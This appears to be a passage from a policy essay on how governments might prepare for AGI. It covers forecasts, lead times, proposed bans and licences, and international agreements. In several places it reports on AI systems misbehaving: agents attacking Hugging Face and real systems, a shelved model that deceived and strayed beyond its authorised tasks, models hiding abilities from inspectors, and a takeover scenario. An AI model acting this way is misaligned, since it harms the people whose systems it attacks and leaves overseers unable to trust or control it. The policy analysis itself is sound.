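| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65 per cent chance before 2028 |

The dates for groups are medians. The 2050 and 2047 figures also assume that the milestone comes this century, and would be later without that assumption.

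Much of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the milestone in the Forecasting Research Institute's poll for years after AI had passed an easier test, so Legg and the superforecasters could both be right. The two founders work for a company that competes for investors and staff, which is a reason to discount their forecasts somewhat. Hassabis has also changed his forecast quickly. Earlier in 2026, according to Outlook Business' *We Are at a Threshold Moment*, he thought AGI might be five to eight years away. By October he was saying two to three years.

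The record of such forecasts is poor. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI predictions in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed. Forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the prediction, though the data were limited. The 2026 medians of 2047 and 2050 may be right, but at 21 and 24 years away, they fall within that habitual range.

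Most forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier. In 2020, the Metaculus median was about 2070, nearly four decades later than it is now. Some forecasts have moved later, though. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led work on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. Sarma and colleagues think the general shift is informative but the specific years are unreliable. They also point out that forecasters and AI companies share social circles, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks.

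One forecast about a milestone short of AGI can already be checked. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved with the help of AI. This counts against the more doubtful group, but success is unusually easy to test in mathematics, and a proof is little help in predicting when AI could run a hospital ward.

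The critics are right that nobody knows when AGI will arrive. But anyone who says it is too early to prepare is also predicting that AGI is a long way off. If the date is unknown, AGI might arrive soon. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this contradiction because they predict slow change. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

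### Would there be a warning?

Waiting to plan is much safer if the evidence will be clear before AGI arrives. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked national security practitioners whether reliable warning signs would come first. The practitioners split evenly, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical. Only 5 per cent were very confident. Four in five expected AGI-like systems by 2035.

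Many also doubted that the government could use a warning. In written answers, respondents said there was no framework for deciding how to respond to a sign of lost control. Asked to name the main gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 per cent chose the speed of response and 48 per cent chose legal and regulatory frameworks. A government with those gaps would need an early warning to respond in time.

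Some respondents rejected the whole approach. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence are not useful concepts for policy, and several suspected companies of defining the terms to attract investment.

The survey is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, so people who already thought AI was important were probably more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the work. The survey is better evidence of how prepared government agencies are, because many participants have worked in the agencies that would have to respond to AGI.

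### What happens when early plans are wrong?

Kapoor and Narayanan use encryption as an example of premature restriction. The US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages. It imposed export controls, proposed that the software should always give the government access to messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations lifted these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

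Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements settled the question. The two researchers want governments to fund research that might also settle whether catastrophic misalignment is a real danger.

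The asteroid is a good example of planning before the facts are known. Astronomers had agreed years earlier to issue an international warning if an object of that size had a 1 per cent chance of impact, and they issued one in January 2025 while they kept measuring. Nobody launched a spacecraft to deflect it. The encryption rules, by contrast, took effect immediately and restricted everybody.

In the May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan offer a way to tell these two kinds of measure apart. They call a government intervention more "extraordinary" if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic processes. The more of these features it has, they argue, the stronger the justification it needs. They do not rate the measures below, but applying their criteria would probably give these results.

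| Measure | Restricts anyone before harm appears? | Burdens people who did not cause the harm? | Bypasses the legislature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency and contact list | No | No | No |
| Legal duty to report incidents | Slightly | Slightly | No |
| Shutdown power that the legislature passes in advance | Not until someone uses it | Yes, when someone uses it | No |
| Shutdown order that ministers improvise in a crisis | No | Yes | Largely |
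| Licence for every frontier model | Yes | Yes | No, if the legislature creates it |

An improvised shutdown order is worse than one authorized by law, because the legislature has had no chance to set limits. A government that refuses to plan may therefore resort to the kind of intervention Kapoor and Narayanan most dislike. They similarly warn that policymakers must either invest heavily in resilience or be forced into extraordinary measures later.

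### How different is resilience?

Resilience, their alternative, is the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies that would build it into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building technical expertise in government, improving international cooperation and requiring more transparency from developers
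- setting up early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and defences against known risks
- spreading AI more widely, through competition and open models, and dividing oversight among several regulators.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. Scenario planners could have produced much of the same list. Exercises about rogue AI repeatedly reveal shortages of expertise, early warning and incident reporting, and the 2026 capability-planning pilot also favoured international coordination.

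The two approaches really conflict over the fourth group of policies. Open models help defenders and stop a few companies from becoming too powerful if AI is a normal technology, but they could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this conflict and think compromise will not resolve it. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously for now while better preparing the government to change course.

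Being ready to change course requires much of the same work as scenario planning. A government has to decide what evidence would show that AI was on a different path, watch for that evidence, and have another policy prepared. But planning does not remove the need to choose an initial policy, because a later change cannot affect open models that developers have already released.

Kapoor and Narayanan say governments neglect resilience because it requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and small firms to improve their defences. Restricting a handful of AI companies is easier, because a president can do it alone and the burden falls on the companies that created the risk. But they expect restrictions to gain only a few months, since competitors soon catch up. These are reasons to start building resilience early, whatever one thinks of AGI.

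### Is late preparation worse than early preparation?

Supporters of planning often argue that preparing too late does far more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues compare the two cases. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody had prepared, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvised. If regulators had prepared but it didn't arrive until 2050, the country would have paid early for evaluators and monitoring that it could use in the meantime.

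However, the same researchers warn that this argument can justify almost any level of precautionary spending if taken to extremes. Any programme looks cheap compared with a large enough catastrophe. The harms of excessive caution are also harder to see, because they include research that nobody starts and rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

The case for planning early can depend on an estimate of damage that nobody can check. Suppose, using invented figures, that a testing team costs £10 million a year. If AGI comes in 2050 instead of 2030, the country will have paid for 20 extra years, or £200 million. If having the team in 2030 would avert £5 billion of damage, the spending is worthwhile as long as the chance of early arrival is above about 4 per cent. If somebody claims instead that the team would avert £5 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.004 per cent, or else the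 same 4 per cent chance justifies a team a thousand times as large.

A finance ministry can decide whether to fund an AGI team now by asking what would be lost by waiting. If officials could set up the team in six months at any time, and they expected at least a year's warning, they would lose little by waiting, however terrible the catastrophe. If they needed three years to recruit and train it, they could lose nearly everything. The size of the disaster matters only for measures that would come too late if delayed. The ministry should also require the people proposing each programme to show how it would reduce the damage, which is much harder than describing the damage.

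Uncertainty about the benefits should count against expensive measures before cheaper ones. The £1 million contact system in the earlier example had a threshold of 1 per cent. If officials had overestimated its benefit tenfold, and it was really £10 million rather than £100 million, the threshold would rise to 10 per cent, and some would still support it. The £20 million version would then cost twice the damage it prevented, so it would not be worth buying even if the disaster were certain.

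### Regulating before and after a technology takes hold

David Collingridge, a British academic, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can redirect it fairly easily but does not know what needs changing. By the time the problems are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that can be corrected later.

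The second difficulty is already partly visible in AI. For example, the EU exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before its rules apply. Regulators who act late can also go too far. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause a public backlash like the one that held back nuclear power for decades after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

The encryption case illustrates the first difficulty, though the government could lift its restrictions. A mistaken rule may last for years and do real damage, but a legislature can repeal it, whereas no one can recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. This favours early action only where that action is easy to reverse. An unissued draft order is easier to abandon than a licensing system, which creates companies and officials with an interest in keeping it.

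*Radical Optionality* applies this reasoning to AI and argues that governments should build capacity now while leaving their regulatory options open. It assumes a real possibility, within ten years, of AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. It also assumes that there is deep uncertainty about what such AI could do, and that it will eventually need some government oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change on that scale to take decades. But they also want more technical expertise in government, so the case for the cheaper preparations holds even if the first assumption is wrong.

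### Contingency plans without early regulation

CNAS has proposed a way for the US government to prepare without regulating first. Its researchers want to avoid burdensome rules on AI companies and warn against policies based only on speculative fears. But they also oppose waiting for full evidence, because effective safeguards take time to develop.

Under their proposal, the White House science office would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, on a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing for dangerous capabilities. The government would use the plan only if voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. Agencies would also report regularly to Congress and prepare responses to particular risk scenarios so that they could change policy quickly.

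Writing such a plan would take some officials' time and impose nothing on developers. If AI progress stalled, the government could leave it unused. The objection that wrong plans do damage is therefore much weaker here, though a sceptic might worry that ministers or officials would be tempted to use a plan because it was already written. An expiry date would help, since somebody would have to justify keeping the plan every few years.

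One of the proposal's more serious weaknesses is that it doesn't define "inadequate". Unless somebody does, companies and officials will argue about it for months. One possible trigger would be a developer's refusal to let government testers examine a new model within 30 days. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, so officials could practise now by deciding what they would do if one of them missed the deadline.

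A plan to make testing compulsory also does not give the government the legal power to do so. If Congress had to pass a new law after the voluntary system failed, the government would lose much of the time the plan was meant to save. Congress could instead grant the power in advance and have it take effect only when the trigger is met. That would be a form of early legislation, but companies would have no new duties until then.

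### What can wait and what cannot

The latest sensible start date for a preparation is the expected arrival date of AGI minus the time the preparation takes (its lead time). The table uses three of the forecasts above, with 2032 and 2047 taken to mean the middle of those years. The lead times are rough assumptions.

| Preparation | Lead time | Latest start for AGI at the end of 2027 | For AGI in 2032 | For AGI in 2047 |
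|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a lead agency and build a contact list | 1 month | November 2027 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2047 |
| Recruit outside experts and get them security clearance | 18 months | Mid-2026 | End of 2030 | End of 2045 |
| Pass a law on emergency shutdowns | 2 years | End of 2025 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2045 |
| Expand unemployment insurance and retraining | 5 years | End of 2022 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2042 |

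An official sure of the 2047 date could put off everything in the table for more than fifteen years. One who expected AGI in 2032 would need to start only the employment reforms soon. But one who took Legg's forecast seriously would already be late for three of the four items. Regulators have no reliable way to choose between the forecasts, so it makes sense to start with the items that take a long time to set up and cost little to maintain.

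It is not too early to take these security measures, whenever AGI arrives and even if it never does. AI agents have already broken into real systems, so regulators could use the contacts, the experts and probably the shutdown law now.

Economic measures depend more on when AGI arrives, and many of them can wait until changes appear in jobs, wages and productivity. New rules for automated firms and professional licences can also wait until regulators see how those firms work. A requirement to license every frontier model would be costly and hard to reverse, so a government with doubts about it could draft the law but delay enacting it.

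Governments can set the level of unemployment payments later, but they need to start building the system that delivers them now. Sarma and colleagues point out that expanding insurance, building retraining capacity and letting workers take their benefits from one job to the next takes years of legislative and administrative work. If AI then replaced workers gradually, a labour ministry could adjust the payments as employment figures came in. If it replaced them suddenly, retraining might not help much, because there might be few comparable jobs to retrain for.

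## Is planning too weak for the risk?

Other critics agree that governments should start now but think contingency plans are far too little. They make four separate arguments. The danger may come without a warning that governments can act on. One country cannot govern models that companies build abroad or that anyone can download. Without the power to stop development, governments can only plan to manage the aftermath. And a plan may reassure people who ought to be worried.

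### Danger without a usable warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2017 essay that there is no fire alarm for AGI. A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, and Yudkowsky expected no event to let people act on AI risk in the same way. The events of 2026 count somewhat against this. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. People did react to a warning, but largely with essays, bills and voluntary agreements.

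The speed of AI progress may be a bigger problem than silence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The earlier lead-time calculation for triggers would then no longer hold, because it assumes steady progress. If AI research became twice as fast, a trigger meant to give 12 months' warning would give only six, and the response would be half ready. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic makes this scenario realistic.

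A regulator can depend less on warnings by scheduling some measures at fixed points. For example, it could require an outside inspection before every very large training run, whether or not anyone was alarmed. But inspectors might miss abilities that a system hid, so the main benefit would be extra time.

There may not be much time. In September, Amodei thought misaligned agents could, within six to 12 months, build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Few legislatures could pass a new law and staff a regulator by then.

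### Models built abroad or free to download

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, cites data that put the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 14 per cent and the EU's at 5 per cent. The data cover only a fraction of AI supercomputers, but the gap is so wide that better data would probably not change the ranking.

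In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Markham argued that a one-sided moratorium would constrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on, and that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme (Hansard, 2026). The claim about hiding is doubtful for training, since the largest runs need data centres that cost billions and can use as much electricity as a small city. It is much more convincing for finished models, which a thief can copy and carry away.

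Regulators have some time to prepare for freely downloadable models, because the best of these are usually some months behind the leading proprietary ones. If the gap were four months, a regulator that learned what a new proprietary model could do would have about that long before criminals could download something similar. Banks and hospitals could repair a lot of software in that time. Once such a model was public, a shutdown order wouldn't help much, so plans for this scenario have to consist mainly of defences.

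That works only if the regulator finds out what the proprietary model can do, for example through an agreement with Britain's institute.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a halt

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that preparing for the aftermath is pointless because there would be no aftermath to manage. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues in four steps:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training and do not design them piece by piece, so they cannot choose a system's goals precisely or read them off afterwards.
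2. The goals a system acquires may fit what its developers wanted during training and diverge from it once the system is far more capable.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would take the resources it needed, and people would be unable to stop it.
4. Engineers usually learn from failure, but here their methods would have to work on the first system capable of killing everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim that e in the earlier cost formula, the share of the loss that a measure averts, is about zero for anything a government does after a superintelligence exists. A measure with an e of zero is never worth funding, however large the loss.

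They therefore want an international halt. Countries would put powerful AI chips in monitored facilities, and the book suggests limiting anyone outside those facilities to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. Countries would also ban publishing research on more efficient training. If a country refused to stop, the others would have to be willing to destroy its data centre.

The fourth step is difficult to answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes companies can build it safely nor how he would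 discover that he was wrong.

The second and third steps are less certain, because they concern systems that nobody has built. Evidence from current models is mixed. Anthropic concluded that its models had acted recklessly in the 2026 break-ins, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

An official who gives the book's scenario even a small chance has reason to want some power to prevent it. But most scenarios in this kind of planning, such as criminals attacking banks with a downloaded model, leave people who need help afterwards, and a government that prepared only for extinction would not be ready to help them.

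### Britain's proposed ban

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI projects*. The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

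ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate it. It would also restrict work on four "precursor" skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

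The draft would greatly affect existing companies because it also bans AI systems from doing a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of its shorter research tasks on their own. A laboratory in London could probably keep using such agents if a person approved their aims and methods before each important stage, so much of the ban's effect would depend on how courts defined a stage.

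The draft bill would not criminalise work done wholly abroad, so developers could move. For this reason, it also obliges the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel concedes that the bill may not secure an international agreement on its own, but says it would force the government to confront the threat.

UK ministers refused to support a ban on superintelligent AI, saying it was not the "right approach", but left open narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted action*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

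Opponents of a moratorium usually say it would be unenforceable, as Lord Tarassenko did in the January debate. Supporters replied with precedents. Lord Clement-Jones cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which countries negotiated during the Cold War, though it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. Industry was also developing substitutes for the chemicals the protocol restricted, while superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

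Lord Hunt's example was Britain's rule that scientists may not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. He recalled that when the Warnock committee proposed it, embryos survived for only two days. The rule is a good precedent for setting a limit before anyone can reach it, but scientists had much less to gain by breaking it than an AI company would have by breaking a limit on AI.

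An American ban would matter more, because most of the leading developers are in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would impose one and also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026). In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thinks AI legislation has better prospects once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, although the White House may resist it.

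### Licences for training and computing power

A licensing system would let development continue with a regulator's permission. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three kinds of licence:

- A training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.
- A compute licence for data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They would have to track their hardware and know their customers.
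- An application licence for products built on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the developer has not made the model significantly more capable.

The first two thresholds complement each other. A data centre just below the compute threshold would need 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to reach the training threshold. A developer that wanted to finish sooner would have to use a licensed site or spread the work across many small ones. In theory, a dozen such small sites could finish in just over three months.

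However, more efficient algorithms would gradually undermine the training threshold. Negele and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer two years from now could match a model trained today with 10²⁵ operations using about a ninth of the computing power, and would not need a licence. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would require more and more small firms to get licences. This is also why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as chips.

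ControlAI would forbid some capabilities in AI systems of any size, including the ability to improve other AI. Every leading developer now uses AI in its research, so a regulator would have to make these companies change how they work before it could issue licences on these terms.

### Amodei's power to block and compulsory wait

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or approved third parties would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The authorities could block a model's training or use if its safeguards were too weak for its capabilities.

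Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The responsible agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

The wait would slow developers most when progress was fastest. If each model helped to build the next, a 60-day wait would limit a developer to six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to four, however quickly its AI worked. But the rule doesn't limit how much more capable each generation can be. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A company might also present one large advance as several small ones to avoid the wait, so the law would need to define "much more capable" precisely.

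Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think judging models one at a time is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. If they are right, a regulator could have the power to block a model but never know when to use it. The wait avoids this problem because it applies to every large advance.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What it depends on |
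|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's halt | All work towards superintelligence, everywhere | Agreement between the United States and China, and a way to find hidden chips |
| The British bill | Superintelligence and automated AI research in Britain | Other countries passing similar laws |
| ControlAI's licences | Large training runs without approval, and some capabilities at any size | Thresholds that keep up with better methods |
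| Amodei's principles | Models whose safeguards fall short, and rapid succession from one model to the next | Tests that can detect danger, and a definition of a large advance |

### Do companies keep their own limits?

A government might not need any of these laws if companies reliably stopped at their own thresholds. Two decisions in 2026 suggest that companies sometimes stop temporarily.

In February, Anthropic revised its scaling policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. TIME reported that the company saw little sense in binding itself while competitors moved ahead. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A regulator whose plan relied on the old promise would have lost part of that plan without having any say.

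In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market, so its standards had some effect on its decision.

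The two cases are less contradictory than they look. OpenAI delayed a release and had another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market in November. Anthropic had promised a much greater sacrifice, a pause in development that could have lasted until it solved a difficult problem. A company can stay ahead of its rivals if the delay is shorter than its lead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably used up much of a lead of several months. Regulators can perhaps expect companies to accept delays of weeks or a few months, but they should not expect any company to stop for years while the others carry on.

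OpenAI's decision also shows the limits of a threshold that only the company can interpret. A regulator would need both models' results to know whether GPT-6.2 was safer or was given an easier test.

Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long, and 14 days is barely enough for one outside evaluation. Safety and security research is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

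*Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check the original training date or the new one. But Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A regulator could create a similar risk by requiring companies to register the planned start of each large training run and fining them for false entries.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that voluntary promises are not enough. He argues in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) that one company going back on its commitments could endanger the public. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI doubts that Anthropic will act on this, because the only federal bill it had backed would have restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models. Bullock suggests testing this by writing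 the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

### Can a plan reassure people falsely?

Westover and Sheffield warn that Amodei's proposal could end in "safety-washing", with companies continuing dangerous work with official approval. A preparedness plan could have a similar effect. When peers called for a moratorium in January, the minister pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models. A listener could easily have missed that the institute had no power to stop any of them.

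Companies can also learn to satisfy a rule without changing much. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. A regulator that collected only the compliance framework might know little about what the company would do.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI preparedness plans make the public or ministers complacent, but Britain's influenza plan shows that serious gaps can persist for years despite a detailed plan. Abandoning plans would leave the same gaps and make them harder to see, so it would be better to publish the gaps. For each scenario, a regulator could state whether the government could stop the AI system, limit the damage or do neither. In the Take-Off scenario, most countries today would have to answer "neither". An outside body should check these answers, since officials have an interest in overstating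 their readiness.

### What a country without leading developers can do

Negele and colleagues look at what Europe could use to influence foreign developers. Europe's strongest technical asset is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines used to print nearly all advanced AI chips. In principle, the Netherlands and its partners could influence who gets to build the next generation of data centres.

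Europe would find it hard to use the threat of restricting ASML's exports. ASML depends on American technology and staff, and Europe relies on the United States for security, cloud services and energy. Tighter restrictions on China could bring economic retaliation and speed up China's efforts to make its own machines. National governments also mostly decide export controls themselves, so all 27 would struggle to act together in a crisis.

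Access to customers is a more usable form of pressure. The EU has about 440 million consumers, and AI companies need foreign sales to pay for their training runs. The EU could therefore demand safety information or guaranteed access to models in return for market access. Most of the leading companies have already signed its code of practice. This influence also has limits, because a company can withhold a product from Europe, and the American government could restrict exports of its most capable AI.

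A country like Portugal or Kenya has far less of either. It could join with others to bargain for test results and incident warnings, or make them a condition of large government contracts. It can also regulate the data centres on its territory. Europe might have more to offer as a neutral supplier of verification tools, such as hardware that would let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement. These tools would be useful under almost any treaty, but most still need to be developed.

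Expertise is probably the easiest gap to close. The EU AI Office started with a budget of €46 million, less than half that of Britain's institute, despite having much stronger powers and a larger territory. Negele and colleagues blame this kind of shortage more on political priorities than on a lack of talent.

Their main recommendation is that the president of the European Commission order an AGI preparedness report, to be written by a prominent, technically credible author within about six months. The proposal is modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. That is a mixed precedent, since the EU had fully implemented only 43 of Draghi's 383 recommendations a year later. A report would help governments agree on priorities, but in the meantime they could hire evaluators and arrange access to test results.

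### The international proposals of late 2026

Several leaders have recently proposed agreements that might reach developers abroad. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill.

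A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop a global framework backed by independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

Neither proposal would halt development. For a regulator in a country without a frontier developer, incident disclosure would be the most valuable part of the Manchester Compact, because it could provide warnings that no domestic law can compel. A principle that humans must keep control would be much less useful unless the text required specific action from governments when a company broke it.

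The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the compact an advantage over the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, but neither the United States nor China did, and it sets no common risk limits. The two countries may readily sign something weak, but getting them to accept inspections will be much harder. They have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei mentions in his November essay.

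Treaties are slow even when countries agree. The Chemical Weapons Convention, another of Lord Hunt's precedents, opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. If countries agreed on a binding AI treaty by Guterres's deadline and ratified it at the same pace, it would take effect in early 2032, the year the median American national security practitioner expects AGI. Governments could apply parts of a treaty provisionally before then, but they would need to have inspectors and legal powers ready at home.

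### Does planning compete with stronger measures?

Supporters of a ban still want contingency plans. The draft British bill would require the home secretary to prepare them within six months, covering the armed forces, the police, critical infrastructure and communication with the public. Officials would have to test them at least every six months. The plans would also have to cover a superintelligence built abroad, because a British ban could not prevent one.

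Stronger measures depend on much of the same preparation. An official who wants to block a training run has to know about it, understand the test results and show a court why the run is dangerous. To enforce a halt, a government needs a register of large data centres and people who can inspect them. A government that passed a ban without any of these would probably spend the first year or two acquiring them.

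Planning and regulation compete for parliamentary time and a small number of experts, and a minister who dislikes regulation can offer a plan as a substitute. Burnham's decision to put international principles first also risks delay, since a British bill could wait years if the negotiations stalled. Legislators could guard against this by setting a date after which they will consider the domestic bill regardless of the negotiations.

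Planners can help by including the power to block training among the response capabilities they assess. In an exercise based on Take-Off, they could run the same crisis twice, once with today's powers and once with authority to stop the training run before it finished. If players had a realistic chance of containing the crisis only in the second version, ministers would have a specific reason to seek that power. A regulator in a country without a frontier developer would probably find that another government had to hold the power, and could then work out what to ask of Washington or Beijing.

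## Does planning for AGI displace more tractable regulation?

Officials who spend time on AGI have less time for biased recruitment software, AI-assisted fraud and faked sexual images. These problems already harm people, and regulators have a fair idea of what to do about them. Critics who object to AGI planning on these grounds may mean that it uses up attention, staff and money, or legislators' time. The evidence is much better for attention than for the other two.

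### Where the objection comes from

The fear that people will spend resources on the wrong AI risks dates back to at least a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It became a public dispute in 2023, as governments prepared for the AI Safety Summit. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public debate about risk, recounts how *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Other critics added that talk of extinction served technology companies' interests.

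In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee supported this objection in *Large language models and generative AI*. It called concerns about existential risk exaggerated and said they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It also thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety. But the committee asked for several of the preparations that AGI planners want, including compulsory safety tests for high-risk models and an urgent assessment of the warning signs of a catastrophe. It wanted the assessment because the government's chief scientific adviser had confirmed that nobody had agreed on any such signs.

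The committee considered it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. One of its witnesses, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had pointed out that the models of the time could not make and carry out long-term plans. This limitation is less reassuring now that AI agents can complete a day's software work.

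Another version of this objection comes from poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the existential framing reflects the concerns of wealthy countries, and cites Kenya's online misinformation campaigns as a harm that predates large language models. A Kenyan regulator that copied the British scenarios unchanged might well prepare for problems that concern wealthy countries more than Kenya.

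### Does talk of catastrophe distract the public?

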